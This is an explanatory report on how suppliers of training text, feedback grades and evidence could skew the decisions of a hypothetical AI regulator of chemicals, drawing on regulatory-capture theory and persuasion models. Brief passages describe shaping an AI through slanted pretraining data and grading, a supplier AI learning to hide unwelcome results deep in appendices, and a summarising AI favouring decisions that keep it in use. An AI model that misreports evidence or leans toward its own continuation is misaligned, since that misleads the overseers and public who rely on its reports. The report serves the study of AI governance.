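# Informational capture of an AI steward by suppliers of its data and feedback

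## What an AI steward is and how regulators come to be captured

An AI steward is a powerful AI system with authority to oversee or decide some public matter for everyone's benefit, such as which medicines may be sold or how much a factory may emit. Like a human regulator, it would depend on others for most of what it knew. Firms would send it test results, professions would write the literature it learned from, and experts would grade its work. A supplier is anyone whose texts, evidence, measurements or grades the steward relies on, whether a firm, a state, a profession or another AI. Informational capture happens when suppliers turn the steward's decisions toward their own interests through what they tell it, show it, grade it on or teach it. They can do this without bribing it, breaking into it or changing its stated goals. The worry comes from the study of human regulators. Economists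 and political scientists have argued for more than half a century about how agencies end up serving the industries they oversee.

### How close anyone has come

No such steward exists. The nearest in name is Albania's Diella. Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the country's information-society agency built Diella as a chatbot with Microsoft and OpenAI technology, and that the government then gave it ministerial rank. Prime Minister Edi Rama set out the plan for Diella's work in public procurement in a speech that appears in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people are to make the decisions. A virtual file on each business will draw on more than 40 public registers.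 Much of this is still a plan, and the same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

A second case is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which uses AI software to screen scientific literature and extract data for its chemical assessments. It also plans an "AI Chemist Assistant" to search repositories for human reviewers, according to E&E News' *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews*. These tools find and sort material, and agency policy requires a person to verify any conclusion they produce, according to EHN's *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews*. The National Law Review examined the agency's 2025 inventory of 82 AI uses and found practical adoption "much more aspirational than real". The agency classed only one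 use already in operation as "high-impact", the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health, safety or rights.

Outsiders have trouble checking even that much. In March 2026 two campaign groups asked for records on the EPA's use of AI in chemical assessments, including the screening tools it had used for seven chemicals. The agency withheld its impact assessments, and the groups appealed, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026).

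Fuller versions of an AI steward exist so far only in theory. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) defines "bounded superintelligent authority" as an arrangement in which an AI system far more capable than any human institution holds a public role, and a constitution confines it to a stated domain, such as checking compliance with treaties. National and local bodies keep every power they have not expressly delegated. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve the role, and they must reauthorise it at regular intervals. Rost uses the definition to test theories of government and does not propose an implementation. He argues, among other things, that people would struggle to oversee an agent so much more capable than themselves. In grander versions of the idea, a superintelligence takes over all the key decisions about the course of civilisation and makes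 them for humanity's long-term good, though nobody has shown how to bring that about.

The steward in this report is closer to Rost's version than to the grand one. It works in one field, under a legal mandate and the oversight of human institutions, and it may or may not be superintelligent.

The steward is also trying to serve the public. Rost similarly assumes that the agent at least attempts to fulfil its mandate, because questions of institutional design would be pointless if it pursued ends of its own. Here the assumption also distinguishes capture from the simpler fault of having the wrong goal. A steward that secretly valued producers' profits might license a toxic solvent knowing that it was toxic, and the remedy would be to correct its goal. A well-meaning steward might license the same solvent because every study it had pointed to safety, and an inspection of its motives would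 find nothing wrong.

An AI steward's aims and its beliefs are not perfectly separate, because training can shape what it counts as serving the public as well as what it believes about solvents. Still, a steward can sincerely aim at the public good and have a skewed picture of it, as officials sometimes do.

### How industries capture regulators

The modern theory of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 essay by the economist Stigler. He argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as something that industries buy, because the state can coerce and firms cannot. An industry may want the state to give it a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products, or enforce prices by law. Firms often prefer a bar on competitors to a subsidy, since new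 firms would take a share of the subsidy.

Political parties need votes and resources such as campaign contributions, and they supply regulation to industries that provide them. The public bears the cost, but each person's share is usually too small to be worth finding out about, while the industry gains enough to make organising worthwhile.

Stigler's best illustration is the regulation of trucks. By the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways, every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

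Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's essay never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" and that it claimed too much. Within about a decade of its publication, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulation exists to shelter incumbents. Stigler's statistics also left room for explanations other than industry influence. He found looser weight limits on trucks in states with longer rail hauls, and took this as a sign of railway influence because trucks threatened the railways less over long distances. But a thinly populated state would also tend to have long rail hauls, and it could have allowed heavier trucks because they would endanger fewer people on its emptier roads.

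Little of this trade carries over to an AI steward. It doesn't run for office, and it has no use for campaign contributions or a well-paid job in the industry afterwards. An industry could still lobby the legislators who write the steward's mandate or the company that maintains the system, but that would be the familiar kind of capture, which works by influencing people. Stigler's point about the cost of information does carry over. Whoever has the most at stake in a decision has the most reason to pay to produce facts about it, and everyone else has reason to leave that work to them.

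An older observation is closer to the AI case. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, the law under which a federal commission supervised the railways. Olney predicted that as the commission grew older, it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things", and his prediction did not involve payment. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite the letter as a warning about evidence, because it records what an observer with a stake in the matter expected and does not prove that the commission came to take that view.

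Carpenter and Moss wrote partly to stop people from calling every regulatory failure capture, so their definition is strict. They say capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

Regulation may be turned away from the public interest in the law itself or in the way officials apply it. This must happen consistently or repeatedly, so a single bad licence does not count. Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. "Industry" is shorthand, since a labour union or an activist group could also turn regulation toward its own interests. A rule that suits an industry is not enough to prove capture, because it may suit the industry by accident or because it is a good rule. Carpenter and Moss therefore require intent as well as action,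 though not everyone accepts this requirement.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but do not eliminate it. Evidence that suppliers have influenced a steward would therefore not by itself be a reason to switch it off, because a weakly captured steward could still protect people better than no steward.

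### How information reaches an AI system

Suppliers who don't pay or threaten a steward can influence it only through information. If the steward is built on a language model, the technology behind today's chatbots, they can do this in four ways.

**Pretraining texts.** A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. Developers then run enormous quantities of text from books, websites, journals and manuals through the model. At each point, they shift the parameters slightly to make the fragment that really came next more probable. They try to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that fragment. If the text reads "long exposure to benzene can cause leukaemia"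 and the model gave "leukaemia" a probability of 20 per cent, the penalty is about 1.6. At 50 per cent, the penalty is about 0.7.

Through a vast number of these small corrections, the model learns grammar, facts, and ways of arguing. A claim that appears in thousands of documents has thousands of chances to influence the model, although developers also filter their data and give some sources extra weight. The parameters don't record which document the model learned each thing from.

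**Feedback training.** Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which doesn't ensure that it answers questions well, so developers train it further on judgments of its answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to the same question and a grader picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a second model that gives any answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the chance of a grader preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means that graders should choose it about 73 per cent of the time.

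The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores. In some versions, another AI grades the answers by following written instructions. Either way, the scores reflect what the graders preferred. Training therefore rewards truth where graders reliably prefer true answers, but it also rewards answers that reflect any blind spot the graders share.

Once in use, the model also relies on the documents it reads for each task. For a regulator, these would be the case file, the applicant's submissions, and any search results. Reading them doesn't change the model's parameters, so a study in one case file can decide that case but has no effect on later ones unless someone includes it again.

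**Measurements of results** show what happened after a decision, such as how much a plant released or how many workers fell ill. A steward needs them to tell whether its last decision worked and whether to tighten or relax the next one. They may arrive in the same form as other documents, but the steward uses them to check all its other information. Developers may also use them to train later versions of the system, in which case an error in the figures persists beyond the case it came from.

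Pretraining and feedback training change the model itself, often long before a given case exists. Case documents and measurements change only the information the model works from. A supplier would target the case file to sway a single licence decision, but would do better to influence the training if it wanted to sway every licence decision for years.

### The chemicals steward

Suppose a country has handed the regulation of industrial chemicals to an AI steward. The steward decides which substances producers may sell and limits how much of each a plant may release into the air and water. Its mandate is to protect health and the environment at reasonable cost. Nobody has tampered with the steward, and it tries to carry out that mandate.

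In this country, the producers run the toxicity studies on their own chemicals and report their own emissions. They also employ most of the experts who grade the steward's answers during training, and their scientists wrote much of the technical literature from which the steward learned chemistry and toxicology.

The country is invented, but parts of the arrangement are ordinary. US law allows the EPA to order manufacturers to test a chemical when information about it is lacking. UCSF PRHE (2025), a university programme on health and the environment, says the agency has used this power too little. The law also requires manufacturers, importers, processors and distributors to report what they learn about a chemical's risks. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace-health specialists, relayed the agency's announcement that its staff had worked through a backlog of about 3,000 such notices.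 It makes sense to rely on producers, because they have the substance, the plant and the money. But AI does not remove this dependence. EHN quotes the EPA's chief AI officer conceding that the tool "is only as good as the data that's going in".

No agency has yet trained a steward, so the graders and the literature have no exact counterpart at a real agency, but they are plausible. Judging an answer about liver damage in rats takes a toxicologist, and most toxicologists in this country work for producers.

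Now a producer applies to sell a new degreasing solvent. Pretraining on the technical literature has already given the steward a sense of which doses count as low and which animal results specialists tend to dismiss. Feedback training on the experts' grades has taught it how much caution earns a good mark and how much looks like alarmism. It reads the toxicity studies when deciding on the application. Once it has granted the licence and set a limit, it uses the emissions reports to measure the results. If the reported releases stay low, the steward has no obvious reason to look at the solvent again.

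## What counts as informational capture

A lenient licence for the new solvent would look the same whether the steward had good evidence or had fallen under the producer's influence. Telling the two apart takes a stricter definition of capture, which scholars have found hard to write even for human agencies. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) notes that social scientists have struggled to identify how capture emerges and lasts. *What Is Regulatory Capture?* (Wallach) recounts that Judge Richard Posner has suggested retiring the term.

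### Four conditions

Informational capture has four requirements: a decision-maker depends on a supplier, the supplier has its own interest in the decisions, the decisions repeatedly shift toward that interest, and the shift results from information rather than reward or threat.

The definition needs a baseline from which to measure a shift in the steward's decision. The natural baseline is what the same steward, with the same mandate, would have decided on fair information. Fair information here means what a competent investigator with the same budget and no stake in the result would have supplied.

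Suppose the steward reads the producer's studies and lets a plant release 60 kilograms of solvent a day, but would have allowed only 40 if its information had been fair. If *d*(*s*) is the limit it sets using the supplier's material and *d*(*f*) is the limit it would set using fair material, the shift is *d*(*s*) − *d*(*f*) = 60 − 40, or 20 kilograms a day in the producer's favour. When a steward is captured, such shifts tend to favour the supplier over many decisions.

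Carpenter and Moss define capture as a turn away from the public interest, but people disagree about what the public interest is. Holding the mandate fixed avoids that old dispute. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal agency that supervised national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That left Citibank bound only by the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business, and the bank won in the Supreme Court. The agency had helped a bank it supervised, but Kwak concedes that one can argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper. Critics and defenders of the agency can ask what it would have decided on fair information without agreeing on how to weigh cheap credit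 against high fees. They would still have to agree on what information was fair, which can also be hard.

The dependence condition is strictly redundant, because a supplier's material can't change the decisions of a steward that doesn't rely on it. It is still useful because an outsider can check it before anything has gone wrong. But a steward can be dependent without being captured. In *Protecting the Public Interest*, Bagley (2010) explained to a US Senate subcommittee that most agencies must cooperate with the firms they regulate to get the information they need, and that this cooperation sometimes becomes capture. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, argues that some capture of bank regulators is inevitable and perhaps even desirable, because they can hardly supervise banks without constant contact. He thinks the trouble starts when one party's influence is out of balance.

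Misleading data is error rather than capture when its supplier has no interest in the result. For example, a university laboratory's rats might carry an infection that hides liver damage, so that every solvent it tests looks safe. The steward relies on the laboratory and sets limits that are too loose year after year. Producers benefit, but the laboratory gains nothing and would replace its rats as soon as it found out. If the producers notice that this laboratory never finds liver damage and start sending it all their solvents, the same bad results become a means of capture, because interested parties are now choosing which results the steward sees.

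The requirement of repetition comes from Carpenter and Moss, but it applies a little differently to an AI. Lobbyists usually have to renew their influence over a human agency from case to case, whereas one round of grading could affect every licence a steward issues for years. Capture therefore requires a repeated shift in the steward's decisions, even though the supplier may have acted only once.

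### Well-meaning officials

*Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) describes how an agency acting in good faith may depend on information from the firms it regulates and lack the means to review that information sceptically, or may come to see the world as those firms do. An AI steward that can't run its own toxicity tests is dependent in the same way. If it learned toxicology mainly from producers' scientists, it may also share their outlook.

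The economist Willem Buiter called the shared outlook "cognitive regulatory capture" and used it to explain part of the US Federal Reserve's response to the financial panic of 2007–2008. In the passage Kwak quotes, officials absorb the regulated industry's objectives, interests and perception of reality "as if by osmosis". Only absorbing the perception of reality counts as informational capture, because a steward that took over producers' objectives would have the wrong goal rather than wrong information.

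Kwak's term, cultural capture, covers influence through group identity, status and personal relationships. It overlaps with informational capture wherever these change whom an official believes. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses "information capture" for a narrower case of informational capture, in which a party gains control of a regulator's decisions through excessive, costly information.

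### Whether anyone has to intend it

Carpenter and Moss would not count all of this as capture. Even for cultural capture, they require firms to have intended to shape the regulator's thinking, though the regulator may not know it. They fear that without this requirement, people will allege capture whenever a rule happens to suit an industry, even if the cause was an official's mistake or an agency's drift. They admit that their test may miss real cases, but accept this because they think false alarms are far more common.

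They have some support. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) used data from 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents and found that those who lost a policy fight were more likely to call the process captured. Bagley told the senators he would guess that most allegations of capture express general disapproval of an agency rather than an informed judgment about who had influenced it.

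Wagner, by contrast, argues that information capture doesn't require intent. She says it can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and no participant is trying to manipulate them, because the law requires agencies to consider everything they receive and so favours whoever can afford to send the most. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, also doesn't ask for proof of intent. He would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, and let the agency defend itself. He reasons that most regulatory statutes are meant to protect the public as much as is reasonable, while industry can be expected to want the weakest rules it can get.

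Shapiro's presumption seems hasty for the chemicals steward, because even a perfectly independent regulator would grant most of the licences sought by producers who had dropped their worst substances before applying.

Still, the argument against requiring intent is stronger for an AI steward than for a human agency. Much of its pretraining text comes from people who wrote before it existed. A producer's toxicologist who wrote in a 1995 handbook that mild liver changes in rats were harmless may well have believed it, and can't have been trying to influence a steward. Rilinger (2023), in *Who captures whom?*, points to a similar complication in the failure of California's regulators to detect pervasive market power in electricity. Misperceptions take different lengths of time to develop, so different parties and relationships may cause them. If a belief has built up over decades from many sources,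 an investigator may find nobody who planned it.

Intent matters a great deal for blame and punishment, but much less to the people breathing the solvent or to an engineer trying to correct the steward. From here on, informational capture therefore includes unplanned cases as well as deliberate ones. This broader usage raises the risk of false alarms, so each decision has to be compared with the one the steward would have made with fair information. If it would have granted the licence anyway, there was no capture, however much the producer profits.

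### Other reasons for a bad decision

Bribes and threats change what a decision-maker stands to gain or lose, while information changes what it believes, for example about a solvent it must decide whether to license. This distinction is harder to see in feedback training, because graders' marks act as rewards in the mathematics of training. But after training, the steward treats the favoured kind of answer as a good answer, and doesn't grant a licence in exchange for a mark. Feedback training is therefore closer to teaching than to bribery, even when the graders are dishonest.

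Honest persuasion is the hardest thing to distinguish from capture. In a chapter on US transport rules, Yackee inferred capture from an industry's heavy involvement and consistent success. Wallach objects that the data would look the same if businesses had simply won the argument. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the steward would stand by its decision after learning everything the supplier knew. A decision would pass this test if a producer had argued from all its studies, but might fail if the producer had withheld three unfavourable ones.

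If the steward's mistakes were equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, 17 or more out of 20 would favour producers by chance only about one time in 780. An imbalance this large needs an explanation, but the infected rats would explain it as well as capture would.

Sometimes a steward favours an industry because of its mandate rather than its information. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated US offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, had to promote drilling as well as keep it safe. Shapiro treats this dual mandate as a subtle form of capture. Wallach, however, reports Christopher Carrigan's finding that a broad public consensus supported putting energy production first. Whoever is right about the agency, a steward with such a mandate would favour drilling even with perfect information. To change that, the legislature would have to rewrite the mandate.

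A computer break-in also differs from informational capture, because it involves unauthorized access. Someone who secretly alters the steward's toxicity database has broken in, but publishing misleading papers that developers later collect as training text requires no unauthorized access.

### Strong and weak capture

Strong and weak capture differ in how much harm the public suffers, whatever the regulator's motives. Carpenter and Moss point out that a regulation could exist wholly to serve an industry and still be only weakly captured, if the public was better off with it than without it. Suppose the chemicals steward would prevent 100 deaths a year with fair information, but prevents only 70 because producers have shaped its evidence. Other things being equal, this is weak capture, and switching the steward off would lead to 70 more deaths a year. Under strong capture, the steward might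 give people so much false confidence in dangerous products that they would be safer with no regulator.

Even then, abolition isn't always the right answer. Stigler worried about regulation that kept out competitors, and established producers could still try to get it by sending the steward alarming studies of a newcomer's safer solvent. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make rules weaker or enforcement laxer than the public interest requires. If producers had weakened the steward's limits until they were useless, abolishing the limits would give the producers what they wanted. The better remedy might be to start again with a new regulator.

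Capture also counts as strong if the regulator needs to be replaced. That is a demanding test for a human agency, which takes years to rebuild. But if developers could easily retrain an AI steward, replacing it might be worthwhile for even a slight skew, and almost any capture would count as strong. For an AI, the comparison with no regulation is therefore a better measure of how severe the capture is. A replacement also might not help much if developers trained it on the same literature.

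### Hard cases

If the producer's studies of the solvent are complete and correct, the steward can rely on them and grant the licence the producer wants without being captured, because fair information would have led to the same decision. Baxter warns that losers tend to allege capture even when the result was right. Interested suppliers can also be useful. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can spend money on activities that only win over a regulator, or on activities that also produce information and so improve the regulator's policies. In the model, the ability to win the regulator over can lead the industry to produce more information. A steward that ignored every interested supplier would lose accurate evidence as well as false evidence.

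The solvent might also damage hearing, which nobody has paid to test. The producer tested for cancer and for liver and kidney damage, and reported everything it found. Whether this is capture depends on what a disinterested investigator would have done with the same budget. If similar solvents were already suspected of harming hearing, such an investigator would have tested for it, and the producer's choice of tests has shifted the decision. If nobody had any reason to suspect it, the steward is merely ignorant. One missing test is weak evidence of capture. The evidence would be stronger if, across dozens of substances, the missing tests were usually those most likely to lose producers a licence.

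Competition between suppliers doesn't always prevent capture. Suppose a rival firm sells another degreasing solvent and eagerly reports the faults of the first. Both solvents drift as vapour into the houses next to workshops, but both firms measure only the air inside the workshops. Neither mentions the drift, because a rule on it would cost them both money. They may never have discussed this, so a definition that required a plan would exclude it, but it meets all four conditions if the two firms together count as the supplier. If one solvent hardly drifted, its maker would gain by pointing out the problem, and the blind spot would probably last only until that firm noticed the difference.

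The supplier may be an AI. A producer could train one to write licence applications by rewarding the drafts that the steward approves. Without anyone telling it to mislead, the AI might learn that applications are more likely to be approved when unwelcome results are placed deep in an appendix. If this shifts the steward's decisions, it is capture in the producer's interest.

An AI that the government runs to summarise studies for the steward has no such client. It might still leave out certain results because it learned from the same producer-written literature, and so pass on the producers' influence. It would itself be an interested supplier if training had made it favour particular decisions, such as those that kept it in use. Applying this test doesn't require settling whether an AI can really want anything. The laboratory's bias disappears once it replaces its infected rats, whereas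 an AI with an interest in the outcome would tend to find another way to bring it about.

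## Why an honest and highly capable decision-maker can still be captured

None of the four conditions for informational capture requires the steward to be corrupt or unintelligent. A highly intelligent steward that knows producers want their licences can still fail to see through what they send it. Economists have studied this problem in human decision-makers since at least the early 1980s. They often assume that the decision-maker reasons perfectly and then work out how much an interested party can still influence the decision, which makes their results easy to apply to a highly capable AI.

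### The argument and its premises

To decide well, the steward needs facts that it doesn't have, and parties with a stake in its decisions hold or produce those facts. Reasoning cannot make up for what the steward never observed. If these claims are true, good intentions and intelligence are not enough to prevent capture. The argument shows only that capture is possible, not inevitable, and a critic could object at every step.

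A very capable steward could, to some extent, predict a solvent's toxicity from its molecular structure, and the better it became at this, the less it would need from producers. But such predictions rest on earlier measurements, and in the steward's country many of those came from producers too. And however well the steward understood chemistry, it could not deduce how much solvent a plant released last Tuesday or whether the plant's workers wore their masks.

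Whether interested parties hold the facts depends on how much a government spends to collect its own. A government could run its own laboratories and put its own sensors at the factory fence, and the argument would fail wherever it did. But it probably wouldn't do this everywhere. With thousands of substances on the market, public laboratories would have to choose which to test and rely on producers' data for the rest. A producer also knows things that outsiders can't cheaply discover, such as which impurities its process leaves in the solvent or which experiment it abandoned halfway.

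Better reasoning cannot distinguish two cases whose files are identical. Suppose one of two solvents damages hearing, but neither has been tested for this and their case files are the same. Any method of deciding from the files, however sophisticated, will treat the two solvents alike. If the steward approves both, it is wrong about the one that damages hearing, and if it rejects both, it is wrong about the other.

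The steward has more to go on than the file, however. It knows that the producer wanted a licence, and it can ask why the file includes no hearing test. Sometimes this suspicion lets the steward infer everything the producer left out, but in other cases it can infer nothing, even when it understands exactly what the producer is doing.

### A study the steward fully understands

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a person can profitably persuade someone who knows that the persuader is choosing the evidence for his own benefit. Their main example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The numbers in that example also apply to a producer persuading the steward.

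Suppose the steward and a producer both know that 30 per cent of new substances are safe. The steward thinks approving an unsafe substance is as bad as rejecting a safe one, so it approves any substance with at least a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Without a study, it rejects everything. The producer wants approval whether or not its substance is safe. It designs a study, the steward sees the design, and the producer has to report the result honestly.

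A study that perfectly separated safe substances from unsafe ones would win approval for 30 per cent of them. The producer can do better with a blunter study, which passes every safe substance and also 3/7 of the unsafe ones. For 1,000 substances, the results are:

| Result of the study | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, so the steward approves | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Fail, so the steward rejects | 0 | 400 | 400 |

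Of the 600 substances that pass, 300 are safe. That 50 per cent chance of safety just meets the steward's standard, so the steward approves all 600, or 60 per cent of all substances. It decides correctly on 300 safe substances and 400 unsafe ones, or 70 per cent of the total. It would have been right just as often if it had ignored the study and rejected everything. The study has raised the producer's approvals from none to 600 without making the steward's decisions more accurate.

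Nobody has deceived the steward. It knows that the producer designed the study to win approvals and that half the substances it approves are unsafe, but it can't do better with this evidence. The laws of probability require only that its beliefs after the study average out to its belief beforehand, and they do (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The producer can choose how those beliefs spread around the average. It gets the most approvals by bringing the steward to exactly 50 per cent confidence that a substance is safe as often as possible, because raising its confidence further wouldn't win any more approvals.

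This is capture by the definition used here. If a more informative study would have cost no more, a disinterested investigator would have run it, and the steward would have approved only the 300 safe substances. The shift is the 300 unsafe substances it also approved. The capture is weak because without a steward the producer could have sold all 700 unsafe substances.

This steward already interprets the study perfectly, so more intelligence would not help it do so. Better knowledge of chemistry might help, but not always. Suppose the steward learns to sort substances into two equal groups, one with a 20 per cent chance of being safe and the other with a 40 per cent chance. A producer that knows about the sorting can design a separate study for each group. It gets 40 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second approved, which is still 60 per cent overall, and the steward is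 still right 70 per cent of the time. The new knowledge would improve the steward's decisions if it raised some substances' chance of being safe above 50 per cent, or if the producer couldn't find out about it.

An independent test helps more. Suppose the steward runs its own test on every substance, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, the producer could then win approval for only about 43 per cent of substances, even if it designed its study with the steward's test in mind. The steward would be right 80 per cent of the time, exactly as often as with its own test alone, so the producer's study would still add nothing to its accuracy.

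### Committing to a higher standard

The steward can also improve its position by committing in advance to a stricter standard. Suppose its mandate forbids it to approve any substance with less than a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and producers know this. The blunt study is now useless to them. A producer's best option is a study that passes all 300 safe substances and only about 33 unsafe ones, since 300 out of 333 is 90 per cent. Approvals fall to about 33 per cent of all substances and mistaken approvals to about 3 per cent, so the steward is right about 97 per cent of the time.

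In general, if the standard is *c*, the producer can get a share 0.3/*c* of substances approved, as long as *c* is above 0.3. Under a standard of complete certainty, it would have to run the study that reveals everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly note in a footnote that a decision-maker who can commit to the other side's worst outcome whenever any doubt remains can force full disclosure.

This commitment is hard to keep. Suppose a study leaves a substance with an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and approving it would be better by the steward's own values. A steward that judged each case on its merits would approve it, and producers who expected this would ignore the official standard. The rule works only if the steward follows it even when breaking it looks better. Legislators could perhaps bind an AI to such a rule more firmly than they could bind a human agency.

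The steward doesn't need commitment if it really considers unsafe approvals worse than unnecessary rejections. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who loses more from convicting an innocent person than she gains from a correct verdict, and finds that this makes persuasion less effective. A steward with the same preferences would require more than a two-thirds chance of safety, so it would approve fewer than 45 per cent of substances. But Robertson shows that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how loss-averse the judge is.

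A standard can also be too high. If the best study anyone can afford never raises the chance of safety above 80 per cent, a 90 per cent standard blocks every substance, including the 300 safe ones, and the steward is again right 70 per cent of the time. Whoever sets the standard therefore has to know how good a study could be, and the producers are likely to know that best.

### What the persuasion model assumes

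The producer in this model knows both the starting probability of 30 per cent and the steward's exact threshold. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the first assumption. In that paper, the judge knows how common guilt is but the inexperienced prosecutor does not, so the prosecutor looks for an investigation that will hold up under unfavourable possibilities. An AI steward's threshold may be easier to learn than a judge's. Producers could estimate it from the steward's published decisions, and if they obtained a copy of the system, they could test thousands of applications on it before sending a real one.

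The model also assumes that the producer can't falsify the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a trial before it starts, as with drug trials. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption by making the body that issues the report independent only with some probability. Otherwise, the body releases whatever message the interested party wants.

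In the solvent example, the producer still gets its 60 per cent if the laboratory is independent at least four-sevenths of the time, because it can offset the fake passes by choosing a more accurate official study. Below that share, a pass no longer persuades the steward and the producer gets nothing. A producer might therefore prefer a laboratory that it mostly doesn't control.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would give the persuader a larger gain if the listener is rational and the two share the same starting belief. So 60 per cent is the most that a steward reasoning perfectly from the right starting point would approve. A steward that began with too favourable a view of solvents, or didn't realise how blunt the study was, could approve more.

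Most importantly, a licence is a yes-or-no decision. An emissions limit, by contrast, can take any value, and a steward might set it at its best estimate of the right level. No choice of study could then raise the limit on average, because the steward's estimates must average out to its initial estimate. Kamenica and Gentzkow work through a similar case, in which a lobbyist funds research to influence a benevolent politician. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme one. The lobbyist does best to commission a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less.

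In this model, the lobbyist never gains by funding a slanted study. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that industry-funded studies nevertheless often favour the industry. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that the preferences in their example are too simple. A skew in the steward's emissions limits would therefore need a different explanation from a skew in its licences. The most likely explanation would be that the steward had misjudged how its evidence came about.

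### When silence gives the producer away

Suspicion works best against a producer that already has bad results and wants to hide them. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. He gave a regulated firm and its regulator as another example.

Suppose every producer has a safety score for its solvent from 1 to 10, each score is equally common, and the steward can check any score a producer reveals. If all of them kept quiet, the steward would assume an average of 5.5, so those with 6 or more would gain by revealing their scores. The rest would then average 3, so those with 4 or 5 would reveal theirs. That would lower the average of the silent producers to 2, so the 3s would reveal their scores, and then to 1.5, so the 2s would too. Only producers with a score of 1 would have nothing to gain from revealing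 it, so the steward could infer that any producer that stayed silent had a 1.

Milgrom proved that in his model the salesman discloses everything relevant, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman holds back. One supplier with a stake in the outcome is then enough for a fully informed decision. The steward can work out a hidden score from the producer's decision to hide it.

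This requires communication to cost nothing. The steward must also be able to check what the producer tells it and detect when the producer is withholding something. Milgrom points out that detecting this amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know."

A regulator can seldom tell whether a silent producer hid a bad result or never ran the test. Imagine 100 solvents, of which 40 damage hearing. Producers have tested half of them and found damage in 20. They publish the 30 clean results and say nothing about the other 20. The producers of the 50 untested solvents are silent too, so the steward faces 70 silent producers, 40 of whose solvents are harmful. A silent producer's solvent therefore has about a 57 per cent chance of being harmful, compared with 40 per cent for all solvents. That is a reason for caution, but a steward that refused licences only above 60 per cent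 would approve all 70, including the 20 whose producers hid evidence of damage.

Disclosure also fails to reveal everything if the decision-maker can't take in all the evidence. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has *N* pieces of data but the buyer can absorb only *k* of them, so the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer correctly infers that the rest are no better than the worst item he was shown, but he doesn't learn how much worse they are. This limit would be looser for an AI steward, which could read far more than a human official.

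Even if all of Milgrom's conditions held, they would not protect the steward from the blunt study, because its producer hides nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that allowing the persuader to conceal results doesn't change the outcome of their model, provided that the decision-maker sees which study the persuader chose and can verify any claim about it. In Milgrom's argument, firms have reason to reveal evidence that they already have, but not to produce evidence that they would rather not have. A steward could refuse every licence until a hearing test existed, but it would then be committing to a standard again, and it would delay safe solvents.

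### Rival suppliers

A steward that can't tell when a producer is withholding information might still learn the truth from the producer's competitors. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) assumes that the parties' information is verifiable and examines the conventional belief that competition between them brings out all the relevant information.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want, because it can then rely on the kind of suspicion that Milgrom described. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally sufficient. But competition can make up for a lack of knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying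 to advance the parties' welfare.

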